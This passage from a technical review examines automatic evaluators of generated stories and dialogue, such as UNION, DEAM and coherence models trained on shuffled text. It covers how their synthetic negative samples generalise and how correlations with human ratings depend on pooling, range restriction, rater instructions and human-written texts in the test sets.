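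The pattern across the table is more convincing than any single drop. For poor coherence, the largest drop came from removing substitution, the rule meant to imitate that error. For conflicting logic, the two largest drops came from removing reordering and negation alteration, the two rules meant for that error. If the sizes of the drops were unrelated to the rules, the chance of getting all three of these matches would be about 1 in 96 ($\frac14 \times \frac14 \times \frac16$). The true chance is somewhat different because the test sets share their reasonable stories. Still, the table is good evidence that each rule mainly teaches UNION to detect its own kind of error.

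However, UNION could still mark down stories containing an error after it lost the matching rule. Its correlation on repetitive stories was 0.474, still higher than its correlation on the full set. UNION also did well on chaotic scenes, which no rule imitates directly. Some of this may be real generalisation, but a simpler explanation is that UNION rejected repetitive stories for other faults, since annotators found more than one fault in many stories.

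Removing reordering lowered the correlation on the full set the most, to 0.230. This fits Guan and Huang's finding that conflicting logic is the most common error. But the program also applies reordering more often than any other rule, so removing it changed the training data the most.

### Crude edits and rewritten conversations

A third way to test for unfamiliar errors is to train an evaluator on negative samples made by one method and test it on samples made by another. In their work on DEAM, Ghazarian and colleagues did this with their own method, which spoils a conversation by editing a graph of its meaning, and three older methods that shuffle or replace utterances. They trained an evaluator on each method's samples and tested it on the samples from all four.

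Accuracy was highest when training and testing used the same method. Evaluators trained on shuffled or replaced utterances did little better than guessing on DEAM's conversations, while the evaluator trained on DEAM's conversations could still detect many of the older edits. Ghazarian and colleagues take this as a sign that their negative samples are more useful for training.

The result is also relevant to the earlier concern that DEAM's evaluator might learn to recognise traces of the conversion to graphs and back. Shuffled human utterances contain no such traces, so an evaluator that relied entirely on these traces could not detect shuffling. Since DEAM's evaluator could detect it, it must have learned something else as well.

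The evaluator trained on DEAM's errors may already have been trained on something like shuffling, though. DEAM's contradictions are often also out of place. In the *Sesame Street* example, a speaker who has just said that Oscar was once orange suddenly returns to when their kids were young. Shuffling and replacement cause similar breaks, and so do DEAM's deleted questions. The older methods have nothing like DEAM's swapped pronouns or its small changes to verbs. So the lopsided result could mean that DEAM covers more kinds of error, not that training on subtle errors helps an evaluator recognise crude ones. On DailyDialog++, after all, training on the more difficult negatives alone made two evaluators worse at the easy ones.

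### One error at a time

Guan and colleagues separated errors more carefully in OpenMEVA. Besides human ratings, the benchmark has a large set of human-written stories that a program spoiled in only one way each. For each kind of error, they computed the Pearson correlation between an evaluator's scores and a label of 1 for good stories and 0 for spoiled ones.

Some of the errors closely resemble those that UNION's rules produce. The program repeats four words or a sentence, replaces words with their opposites, adds or removes a "not", or swaps two events. Other errors are new to UNION. The program repeats a sentence in different words by translating it into another language and back, which turns "he hired an attorney" into "he employed a lawyer". It creates errors in characters' behaviour by swapping the subject and object of a sentence or replacing a pronoun with one that refers to somebody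 else. It creates errors of common sense by replacing a tenth of the things in a story with related ones, so that, for example, Jack goes trick-or-treating at Christmas.

The table gives UNION's results. The estimate for equal classes is explained below it.

| Kind of error | Similar rule in UNION's training | Good / spoiled stories, ROCStories | Correlation, ROCStories | Estimate for equal classes | Correlation, WritingPrompts |
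|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Repetition | 4,736 / 4,049 | 0.545 | 0.55 | 0.230 |
| Repetition in other words | None | 4,736 / 3,243 | 0.563 | 0.57 | 0.215 |
| Characters' behaviour | None | 1,022 / 266 | 0.319 | 0.38 | 0.304 |
| Common sense | Substitution | 1,921 / 448 | 0.397 | 0.48 | 0.394 |
| Consistency | Negation alteration, substitution | 455 / 3,666 | 0.168 | 0.26 | 0.366 |
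| Relatedness | Substitution | 563 / 3,570 | 0.205 | 0.29 | 0.211 |
| Cause and effect | Reordering | 476 / 410 | 0.143 | 0.14 | 0.051 |
| Order in time | Reordering | 2,376 / 1,799 | 0.177 | 0.18 | 0.046 |

Some of the correlations are low partly because the two classes differ so much in size. Let $p$ be the share of good stories, and let $d$ be the gap between the average scores of good and spoiled stories, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If that spread is the same in both classes, the correlation is

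$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For a given gap, $r$ is highest when the classes are equal in size. In the consistency test, only 11% of the stories are good, so a correlation of 0.168 corresponds to a gap of about 0.54. With equal classes, that gap would give a correlation of 0.26, which is still less than half the figure for exact repetition. Imbalance has almost no effect on the result for order in time, where 57% of the stories are good and the estimate for equal classes is close to the measured value.

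An evaluator that returned only 0 or 1, tested on equal numbers of good and spoiled stories, would have a correlation of 0.18 if it accepted 59% of the good stories and 41% of the spoiled ones. Accepting about 78% and 22% would raise the correlation to 0.55.

UNION therefore did not always recognise errors it had been trained on. Its training used the reordering rule most often, yet UNION could barely detect two events in the wrong order. It recognised paraphrased repetition as well as exact repetition, although its repetition rule only copied text. This looks like generalisation, but the paraphrases had been through two translations, which may have left odd wording that UNION reacted to.

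Guan and colleagues conclude that evaluators handle errors in single words and sentences better than errors in how sentences relate to one another. A repeated sentence can be detected from the text alone, while detecting that two events are in the wrong order requires some knowledge of the events. Some labels may also be wrong, as with UNION's own reordered and negated stories.

The good stories in the consistency test all contain a negation such as "not" or "hardly". UNION's training probably included many spoiled stories with an added "not", because most sentences are affirmative. If UNION learned to treat "not" as a sign of damage, it would mark down the stories that this test counts as good.

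Results on longer stories suggest that the number of errors matters. The program adds or removes negations in a fifth of a story's sentences, so a longer story has more of these errors, and UNION's correlation for consistency rose from 0.168 on ROCStories to 0.366 on WritingPrompts. Repetition and swapped events affect one place, however long the story is. UNION's correlations for these errors fell, almost to zero for order in time.

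Guan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ordinary human stories, without synthetic errors, and used its perplexity, with the sign reversed, as a score. This score detected errors in the order of events better than UNION did, with correlations of 0.201 on ROCStories and 0.179 on WritingPrompts, compared with 0.177 and 0.046 for UNION. It was useless for exact repetition, with correlations of 0.029 and −0.047. UNION's rules gave it a clear advantage on repetition but none on the order of events, even though reordering made up much of its training.

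### From shuffled news to translations and summaries

Shuffled sentences are the longest-studied kind of synthetic error, so they are the best test of whether skill at detecting synthetic errors carries over to real text. Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (*Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, 2020) trained five coherence models to tell *Wall Street Journal* articles from copies with the sentences shuffled. Three of the models build on Barzilay and Lapata's idea of tracking which people and things each sentence mentions. The other two, the transferable and unified models, were the best available at the time.

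Mohiuddin and colleagues then gave the models pairs of translations of the same news article, one by a person and one by a machine, from translation competitions held in 2017 and 2018. A model was right if it scored the human translation higher. To check that people find the human translations more coherent, the researchers asked three participants to rank translations of 100 short passages, and the participants consistently preferred the human ones. The last column of the table shows the results after retraining on nearly 29,000 pairs of human and machine translations from earlier competitions.

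| Model | Shuffled news | Human or machine translation | The same, after retraining on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% | 48.7% |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Neural entity grid with word meanings | 88.5% | 49.3% | 56.8% |
| Transferable model | 91.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Unified model | 93.2% | 43.4% | 77.4% |

The unified model was the best at detecting shuffled news and the worst at choosing between translations. It chose correctly in 43.4% of 20,680 pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it tended to favour the machine translation. The five models' rankings on the two tasks were almost opposite, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9. Five models are too few to conclude that skill at one task harms the other, but there is no sign that it helps.

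Mohiuddin and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Translation systems of the time mostly worked one sentence at a time, so a machine translation has its sentences in the same order as the human one, and what a model has learned about sentence order is irrelevant. Machine translations are incoherent for other reasons, such as a name or term that changes from one sentence to the next.

Retraining raised the unified model's accuracy from 43.4% to 77.4%, but this may overstate what it learned about coherence. Every negative sample was now a machine translation, so the model could succeed by recognising machine language, much like the discriminators that failed as judges of stories. Mohiuddin and colleagues also measured how well the models agreed with people when ranking machine translations, where recognising machine language helps less. The unified model's agreement rose only from 0.78 to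 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the five models became slightly less accurate at picking the human translation after retraining.

Summaries gave a similar result. On summaries made of sentences copied from news articles, the transferable and unified models agreed with people less than the three older models did (0.38 and 0.35, compared with 0.52 to 0.70). On summaries that systems wrote in their own words, the unified model agreed with people roughly as much as the older models did, but this test had only 60 pairs.

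Retraining was not enough for dialogue either. Mohiuddin and colleagues retrained all five models to find the true next utterance among 100 candidates in conversations from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The unified model scored the true utterance above a wrong one 74.5% of the time, but ranked it first in only 3.5% of cases. The best of the five ranked it first in 18%. The winner of the competition that supplied the data ranked it first in 76%, on a slightly different selection of conversations.

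### Better tests and harder shuffles

RoBERTa is much stronger than these models, and Laban and colleagues needed less than ten minutes of training to bring it to 97.8% on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles. They thought the model had most likely learned to recognise shuffling itself, so they proposed that researchers use the test only on models that have never trained on shuffled text.

A language model can score well on the shuffle test without being trained on synthetic errors. It computes the probability of the original and shuffled versions of a text, and the less probable one counts as shuffled. A medium-sized GPT-2 was right for 91.2% of the news articles, close to the accuracy of the best earlier model trained on the task.

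Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences instead of single sentences. They cut documents to 20 sentences. Shuffling single sentences changes nearly all of the 19 transitions between neighbours, while shuffling blocks of five leaves 16 intact and only the three between blocks can go wrong. A reader has to notice that the blocks are in the wrong order, even though most of the text reads normally.

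| Texts | Who took the test | Single sentences | Blocks of three | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | People | 97.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| News | GPT-2 | 95.3% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Legislation | GPT-2 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Reddit posts | GPT-2 | 89.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
| Average of the three | GPT-2 | 94.5% | 84.2% | 77.9% |

People found large blocks only slightly harder than single sentences, although the blocks took them about 40% longer. GPT-2's average fell from 94.5% to 77.9%. Comparing that average with people's results exaggerates the difference, because people saw only news, where GPT-2 reached 85.3% with blocks of five, nine points behind them. Its near-chance result on Reddit posts is more worrying for story evaluators, since those posts are personal stories. GPT-2 is old and small, so we can infer little about current models from these figures. But the comparison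 between block sizes shows how much of its success depended on awkward transitions between neighbouring sentences.

*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with ROCStories. In 86% of 1,871 stories, the original was more predictable to GPT-2 than a fully shuffled version. The researchers then shuffled only the first four sentences, and the final sentence became less predictable in 50% of stories, the rate expected by chance. Looking through the examples, they found that the final sentence sometimes still made sense, so some of GPT-2's apparent mistakes are faults of the test. In one story, the narrator joins friends at a club, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe, and the friends ask the narrator to stay home the next weekend. The ending works just as well if the account of the accident comes before the remark that the friends love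 dancing.

The best defence of shuffling as training data comes from some of the same researchers who had criticised it. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, again trained only on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles, but changed both the model and the choice of shuffled copies. They used XLNet, a language model of the same generation as RoBERTa, and compared each article with five shuffled copies at once. If $f(D^{+})$ is the score of the original and $f(D^{-}_{j})$ that of the $j$th copy, the loss is

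$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(D^{+})}}{e^{f(D^{+})} + \sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{f(D^{-}_{j})-\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant margin. Suppose the margin is 0, the original scores 2 and all five copies score 0. The loss is then about 0.52. If one copy also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.93, so a single convincing copy accounts for much of what the model has to correct.

To find convincing copies, Jwalapuram and colleagues made more shuffled versions of each article than they needed. At regular intervals, the current model scored these versions, and the five highest-scoring ones became the negative samples for the next stage of training. This resembles adversarial filtering, except that every candidate is a shuffle. Training was unstable with the hard copies alone, so they also compared each article with a large store of earlier negative samples, which a slowly changing copy of the model had encoded.

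The trained model was tested on errors that were absent from its training. In the intruder tests, a sentence from a similar document replaces one of the original sentences. In the story test, the model chooses between a sensible and an implausible ending to a short story. In the summary test, the model compares two summaries from a pool produced by 16 systems, and should prefer the one that experts rated more coherent. Guessing would give 50% in every column of the table.

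| Model and training | Shuffled news | Summaries | Intruder, news | Intruder, Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified model | 94.1% | 46.3% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| XLNet, only the scoring layer trained | 71.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% | 53.5% | 51.7% |
| XLNet, one shuffled copy at a time | 98.2% | 64.8% | 92.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| XLNet, five copies | 98.6% | 66.9% | 92.8% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
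| XLNet, five hard copies and the store | 98.6% | 67.2% | 93.4% | 72.0% | 74.6% |

These results rule out the strongest form of the objection to synthetic errors. XLNet was fine-tuned only on shuffled news, yet it could detect intruding sentences and often pick the sensible ending of a story. The second row shows that this ability depended on training the whole model to detect shuffling. When the researchers left XLNet unchanged and trained only the layer that produces the score, it did little better than the unified model.

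As with UNION's rules and the damaged plots, a better language model helped much more than better negative samples. Replacing the unified model with a fully trained XLNet raised accuracy on story endings by 22 points, while the additional and harder negative samples together added less than three, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs. On summaries, the change of model added about 19 points and the negative samples about two.

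The improvement also did not extend to machine-generated text, the case that matters most for judging generators. Jwalapuram and colleagues collected 1,046 pairs of story continuations by the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, and asked people which of each pair was more coherent. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The unified model agreed with people at 0.463, and the best version of XLNet at 0.473. People agreed with each other at 0.84, after the researchers had removed ties and disputed pairs.

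## What agreement with human ratings shows

Researchers usually report an evaluator's agreement with human raters as a single correlation. That figure depends on the evaluator, but also on which texts the researchers include, who wrote them and what question the raters answered.

### Pooled and within-generator correlation

Suppose generators A and B write three stories each. People rate A's stories 1, 2 and 3, and an evaluator scores them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. People rate B's stories 3, 4 and 5, and the evaluator scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The pooled Pearson correlation, over all six stories, is about 0.76, far higher than UNION's. Within each generator it is zero, because the evaluator gives the generator's worst and best stories the same score.

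Splitting the numerator of the correlation into two parts explains the difference. If $x_{gi}$ is the score and $y_{gi}$ the rating of story $i$ by generator $g$, which wrote $n_g$ stories, then

$$\sum_{g,i}(x_{gi}-\bar{x})(y_{gi}-\bar{y}) = \sum_{g} n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y}) + \sum_{g,i}(x_{gi}-\bar{x}_g)(y_{gi}-\bar{y}_g).$$

The first sum on the right compares the generators' averages, and the second compares stories by the same generator. In the example, these sums are 1.5 and 0. An evaluator that ignored the stories and gave 0 to everything by A and 1 to everything by B would have a slightly higher pooled correlation, 0.77.

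Which figure matters depends on the use. To choose between two generators, someone needs an evaluator that can tell them apart. Picking the best of 16 stories from one generator requires a good within-generator correlation, and the pooled correlation can be high even when the within-generator one is low.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, describe two further options. One is to compute a correlation across generators for each prompt and average the results. The other is to correlate the generators' average scores with their average ratings. If A and B wrote their stories for the same three prompts, both methods would give 1. The same six scores and six ratings can therefore give a correlation of 0, 0.76 or 1.

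Gao and colleagues also defend pooling. They compared these measures using 32 evaluators and 30 sets of ratings, including OpenMEVA's. Pooled Pearson correlation was best at distinguishing between evaluators, and it ranked them most consistently across random halves of the data. Within-generator correlation came third of the four groupings on both criteria. This is a good reason to report pooled figures, but a measure can be consistent without measuring the right thing. An evaluator that only recognised which generator had written a story would do about equally well on either half of the data.

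### UNION within single generators

For each story collection, OpenMEVA has 200 rated stories from each of five generators, so Guan and colleagues could compute both kinds of correlation. The generators range from Seq2Seq, a simple neural network, to a version of GPT-2 with added common-sense knowledge. The table gives Pearson correlations. The perplexity scores come from a GPT-2 model trained on human stories, and their sign is again reversed.

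| Evaluator | Pooled | Seq2Seq | Plan&Write | Fusion | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with knowledge | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNION, ROCStories | 0.412 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity, ROCStories | 0.282 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| UNION, WritingPrompts | 0.326 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity, WritingPrompts | 0.295 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

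With 200 stories, each within-generator correlation is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction, so the differences between generators mean little. The averages across generators are more reliable, and UNION's averages are less than half its pooled correlations. By the earlier approximation, UNION would pick the better-rated of any two ROCStories texts about 64% of the time, but only about 56% when both come from the same generator. For WritingPrompts, the figures are 61% and 53%.

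UNION's advantage over perplexity also nearly disappears. On ROCStories, its pooled correlation is 0.13 higher than perplexity's, but its average within-generator correlation is only 0.02 higher. On WritingPrompts, perplexity is slightly ahead. So in this test, UNION's training on spoiled stories mostly added an ability to tell generators apart.

### Range restriction

UNION's defenders can point out that correlations fall whenever the texts become more alike. Stories by one generator probably vary less in quality than stories by five, and small differences are harder to detect. Statisticians call this range restriction. If an evaluator is equally accurate at every level of quality, and the spread of ratings shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

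$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

An evaluator whose scores correlate at 0.5 with human ratings over all texts would correlate at 0.28 over texts whose ratings are half as spread out, even though the evaluator is no worse.

For range restriction to explain UNION's whole drop on ROCStories, from 0.41 to 0.19, the ratings within a generator would have to be only 44% as spread out as the pooled ratings. Differences between the generators' averages would then account for about 81% of the variance in ratings. On WritingPrompts, they would have to account for about 93%. That seems unlikely, especially because only 35 of the 1,000 stories there had an average rating above four points, so none of the generators can have written mostly good stories. Range restriction probably explains part of the drop on each dataset, but not all of it.

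Disagreement among raters makes the problem worse. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that even a perfect evaluator would not reach a correlation of 1, because human ratings contain noise. That noise does not shrink when the stories become more similar, so it accounts for a larger share of the differences between ratings.

Even if this defence is right, a developer choosing among one generator's stories has to work within that narrow range, so the low correlation still reflects how useful UNION would be for the task.

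An evaluator's agreement with human ratings can also depend on how good the texts are. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found older metrics useful for spotting poor outputs but particularly weak at separating medium outputs from good ones. Guan and Huang checked UNION for this by drawing eight samples from their ROCStories test, some with more low-rated stories and others with more high-rated ones. UNION had the highest correlation with human ratings on every sample, and its correlations varied less than those of the other evaluators. MoverScore, which compares a story's meaning with that of a reference, did much better on samples with more low-rated stories, while perplexity did better on those with more high-rated ones. Each sample still included stories from several generators, so UNION could have raised its correlation by recognising the weaker generators.

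### Comparing whole generators

UNION should be more useful for comparing generators, and Guan and colleagues have some evidence for this. They sorted the 1,000 rated stories in each collection from worst to best, took overlapping sets of 200 consecutive stories, 80 sets in all, and compared every pair of sets. When UNION's average scores for two sets differed significantly, the human ratings usually differed significantly in the same direction. But when UNION's scores did not differ significantly, people could still clearly prefer either set.

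This test was easier than a real comparison in one respect. A set chosen by rating can include stories from several generators, which dilutes any bias towards one generator's style. When a developer compares two generators, each set comes from one generator, so any bias is not diluted.

Averaging can make a very weak dialogue evaluator look strong. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 evaluators on ten sets of human ratings. One evaluator, FlowScore, had a Spearman correlation of 0.14 with ratings of individual DSTC9 conversations. When Yeh and colleagues averaged the scores and ratings for each of the 20 dialogue systems, the correlation rose to 0.90.

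Many such results rest on far fewer systems. Six of the 23 evaluators ranked the four systems in one PersonaChat test perfectly, including RUBER, whose correlation over individual replies was just 0.19. A random ranking would be perfect one time in 24, so guessing would explain about one of the six. Two other test sets have only two systems each, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. One very good or very bad system can also inflate a Pearson correlation, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* notes.

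Agreement with human ratings of individual texts does not guarantee agreement with ratings of systems either. In a Twitter-based test set, BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference, had the highest correlation with ratings of single replies (Spearman 0.34), but its correlation with the average ratings of the 11 systems was only 0.27. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) likewise found that the two kinds of analysis gave inconsistent results, so a paper that reports only one of them does not show what the other would find.

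### From one story collection to the other

An evaluator that measures quality should still work on a different kind of story from those it was trained on. Several research groups trained evaluators on ROCStories and tested them on WritingPrompts, or the reverse. The table compares these results with those for training and testing on the same collection. All the figures are pooled correlations, Pearson for Guan and Huang and for OpenMEVA, and Spearman for Ghazarian and colleagues.

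| Evaluator and test | ROCStories only | Trained on ROCStories, tested on WritingPrompts | WritingPrompts only | Trained on WritingPrompts, tested on ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNION, Guan and Huang | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| BLEURT, Guan and Huang | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| UNION, OpenMEVA | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity, OpenMEVA | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa or Longformer with UNION's rules, Ghazarian and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
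| The same classifiers with damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| The same classifiers with filtered damaged plots | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

In Guan and Huang's own test, UNION lost some of its correlation on the unfamiliar collection but stayed ahead of the other evaluators. In OpenMEVA's larger test, however, UNION did slightly worse than perplexity whenever the collection changed. Perplexity from GPT-2, without any training on stories, did better still, with correlations of 0.25 on ROCStories and 0.30 on WritingPrompts, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 for the transferred UNION. Someone with a new kind of story and no time to retrain would have done as well with an ordinary language model.

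Perplexity's correlation with human ratings differed sharply between the two tests. On WritingPrompts, the perplexity of GPT-2 trained on those stories had a correlation of −0.07 in Guan and Huang's test and 0.30 in OpenMEVA. The likely reason is how the generators chose their words. For OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues wanted to avoid repetition, so they used nucleus sampling, in which a generator picks at random from its most probable next words. Perplexity rates repetitive stories too highly, so the sampling method can determine whether it looks useless or nearly as good as UNION.

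Evaluators trained on damaged plots transferred better between WritingPrompts and ROCStories, in both directions, than those trained with UNION's rules. But on ROCStories, the plot-trained evaluators that learned from WritingPrompts correlated less than half as strongly with human ratings as those that learned from ROCStories. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the evaluator trained on long stories had learned to detect faults that five-sentence stories are too short to contain.

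### Dialogue evaluators away from home

Yeh and colleagues found that most of the 23 dialogue evaluators did best on the data their own developers had used to test them. GRADE, which learns how topics follow one another in a conversation, had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with ratings that its developers had collected for replies to ConvAI2 conversations. Its correlation was 0.22 on a set of TopicalChat replies collected for another evaluator, USR. USR had the highest correlation of any evaluator on those TopicalChat replies, at 0.42. On replies from GRADE's developers, USR's correlation was only 0.06 for DailyDialog but 0.50 for ConvAI2.

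The most extreme case is HolisticEval, which had a correlation of 0.76 on its developers' own ratings, −0.12 on TopicalChat and −0.30 on whole conversations from FED. Part of this drop may be because the raters were asked a different question, since HolisticEval's developers had asked only about coherence.

Yeh and colleagues give several possible reasons why evaluators do better on their developers' own test data. The training conversations often resemble the test conversations, and the developers may have designed the evaluator around features of that data or adjusted its settings until it scored well. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, think that researchers often tune evaluators to their own test data unintentionally. They also cite a competition with nine teams in which evaluators did worse on the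 final test data than on the development data.

Training data can reverse the sign of an evaluator's correlation with human ratings. DynaEval learns to tell human conversations from copies with shuffled or replaced utterances. Yeh and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between its scores and FED's ratings of overall quality. In the DEAM paper, Ghazarian and colleagues measured 0.10 for a released version trained on conversations about emotional experiences, and −0.40 after retraining it on TopicalChat and PersonaChat. They suspect the retrained version did worse because it had fewer negative samples for each human conversation.

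Agreement with human ratings also depends on how the dialogue system produces its replies. Some systems write a new reply, while retrieval systems select an existing one, usually written by a person for a different conversation. USR had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on replies from retrieval systems but only 0.15 on newly written ones. For GRADE, the figures were 0.43 and 0.31. A badly chosen retrieved reply is much like the random replies used as negative samples in training, which may be why these evaluators judge retrieved replies more accurately. But MAUDE, which was also trained on random replies, did worse on retrieved replies than on newly written ones.

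### What the raters judged

OpenMEVA's workers took points off stories for the same four types of error that Guan and Huang had identified when they designed UNION, and UNION's training errors are based on those types too. The instructions to workers give examples about a father who likes watermelon. A story loses one point if he "picked it up and picked it up", and two if he dislikes the watermelon and then asks the narrator to be his girlfriend.

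OpenMEVA's filter had a similar effect. It removed the ratings of workers who gave more than two points to a story that a program had spoiled by methods such as repetition and shuffling, which UNION's rules also use. This excluded workers who honestly thought that a shuffled story still made sense, so the filter selected for people who object to the kinds of damage that UNION has learned to detect.

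Guan and colleagues did not ask raters how interesting the stories were, because earlier research had found that people's ratings of different qualities are highly correlated. This was a reasonable way to save money, but a high correlation on OpenMEVA therefore cannot show that an evaluator recognises interesting stories. UNION did not recognise them in the tests with reader upvotes.

Guan and Huang's original test is also connected to UNION's design, because the stories on which they based the four types of error almost certainly came from the test set. They used 381 unreasonable stories by generators trained on ROCStories. Their ROCStories test set has 400 stories, and their analysis of the rules lists 19 of these as reasonable, which leaves exactly 381. They do not state outright that these are the same stories, but they say that the error labels were "only used in test of UNION", and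 they refer readers to the description of the test data for details of the labelling.

UNION did not train on those stories or their ratings, so this problem is much milder than testing a model on its own training data. But its designers had seen which errors the test contained before they chose the rules. Two later results suggest that this made little difference. UNION's correlation was almost the same on the WritingPrompts stories, which were not among the 381, and similar on OpenMEVA's new stories. However, OpenMEVA is not a fully independent check, since four of its five generators are of the same types as those in the original test.

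The raters in that test also had an unusual instruction not to fill gaps in a story from their imagination. Ordinary readers fill such gaps all the time. If a character is at home in one sentence and at the beach in the next, most people assume she travelled there. Raters who are not allowed to assume this will find more errors of logic.

Dialogue raters have often had a broader task. For the FED dataset, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, had workers judge single replies on eight qualities and then give an overall rating. Mehri and Eskenazi used a regression to estimate how much each quality contributed to that rating. Relevance had the largest share, at 18%, followed by interest at 16% and fluency at 14%. Equal shares would be 12.5%. Random replies can teach an evaluator about relevance, but none of them are labelled bad for being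 dull. As Mehri, Choi and colleagues note, a low correlation need not mean that an evaluator is bad, since the evaluator may measure a different quality from the one people rated.

### Human texts in the test sets

Some test sets include human-written texts as well as machine-generated ones. If the human-written texts are better, an evaluator can do well by recognising human writing, even if it cannot rank the machine-generated texts.

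Ghazarian and colleagues tested their plot-based evaluator on 150 human stories and 150 GPT-2 stories from each collection. Suppose the human stories' average rating was one standard deviation higher, measured within each group. An evaluator that gave every human story 1 and every GPT-2 story 0 would then have a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the ratings. With a gap of two standard deviations, the correlation would be 0.71. The evaluator trained on damaged plots had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the ratings on WritingPrompts, where Ghazarian and colleagues thought GPT-2's stories were easy to recognise.

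This does not show that the evaluator relied on authorship, but it could have learned to, because people wrote all of its positive samples and BART wrote all of its negative ones. UNION's negative samples are edited human stories, so it had less chance to learn the difference between human and machine writing, and the mixed test may have put it at a disadvantage. When Xie and colleagues later tested both evaluators on machine-written stories alone, the plot-based one no longer led on WritingPrompts.

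Yeh and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for dialogue, because three of their test sets use conversations from DailyDialog. One contains replies from fairly strong systems, another contains replies from a weak system, and the third mixes replies from a weak system with human replies. The table gives Spearman correlations for four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Stronger systems | Weak system | Weak system and people |
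|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GRADE | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| USL-H | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| USR | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

All four evaluators did far better on the mixed set than on replies from the stronger systems. Three of them did about as well when the weak system had written every reply, so the human replies cannot be the main reason for their better results. Poor replies seem easy to detect whether or not the set also includes human ones. The fourth evaluator, USL-H, which combines several models, did clearly better on the mixed set. The comparison with the mixed set is rough because the raters of the weak system's replies judged only coherence.

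The FED conversations are also a mixed set. Mehri and Eskenazi describe 124 conversations, 40 of them between two people, while Zhang and colleagues and the DEAM paper both report 125, with 41 between people. On a five-point scale, the average overall rating was 4.60 for people, 4.11 for the chatbot Meena and 3.10 for the older chatbot Mitsuku. If the ratings within each of these groups had a standard deviation of 0.8, an evaluator that only separated people from chatbots would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.47 with the overall ratings.

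DEAM's Spearman correlation on FED was 0.47 for coherence, the quality it was designed to measure, and 0.55 for overall quality. The second figure may be higher because DEAM recognizes human speakers. People scored well above Meena on overall quality but barely above it on coherence, where they averaged 2.94 out of 3 and Meena averaged 2.88. Another possible explanation is that DEAM also learned something about engagement, because its negative samples include conversations with questions and details removed.

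On DSTC9, where every conversation involves a chatbot, DEAM's correlation with overall quality was only 0.20. DEAM may have done better on FED because that set includes human conversations, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The DSTC9 conversations are nearly twice as long on average, and their ratings are noisier because three people rated each conversation instead of five.

Human-written replies do not always get better ratings, even in FED. When workers judged single replies instead of whole conversations, they rated Meena above people on all eight qualities and overall (4.19 versus 3.85 out of 5). An evaluator that scored human replies higher would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

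## Whether evaluators detect poor writing or signs of tampering

An evaluator can do well in training by detecting that a program has altered a text, just as it can agree with human ratings partly by detecting who wrote one. UNION's label of 0 means only that a program changed the story, and Guan and Huang define its score as the probability that a person wrote the story. Any trace the program leaves is therefore as useful for predicting the label as a real fault.

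An evaluator may use traces of tampering as a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a collection of fake news, describes shortcut learning as reliance on rules that work on a benchmark but fail when the data change. Relying on traces is a more serious flaw than missing unfamiliar errors, because the evaluator may not have learned to recognise bad writing at all, even when the errors are familiar.

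### When a trace is more useful than the meaning

A classifier is likely to rely on a trace left by the program that spoiled the texts if the trace is common in those texts, rare in human ones and easy to detect. A wrong verb form is visible within a few words, while detecting a contradiction requires comparing sentences. The trace must also predict the label better than the intended fault does, which can happen because the program may leave a trace without doing real damage.

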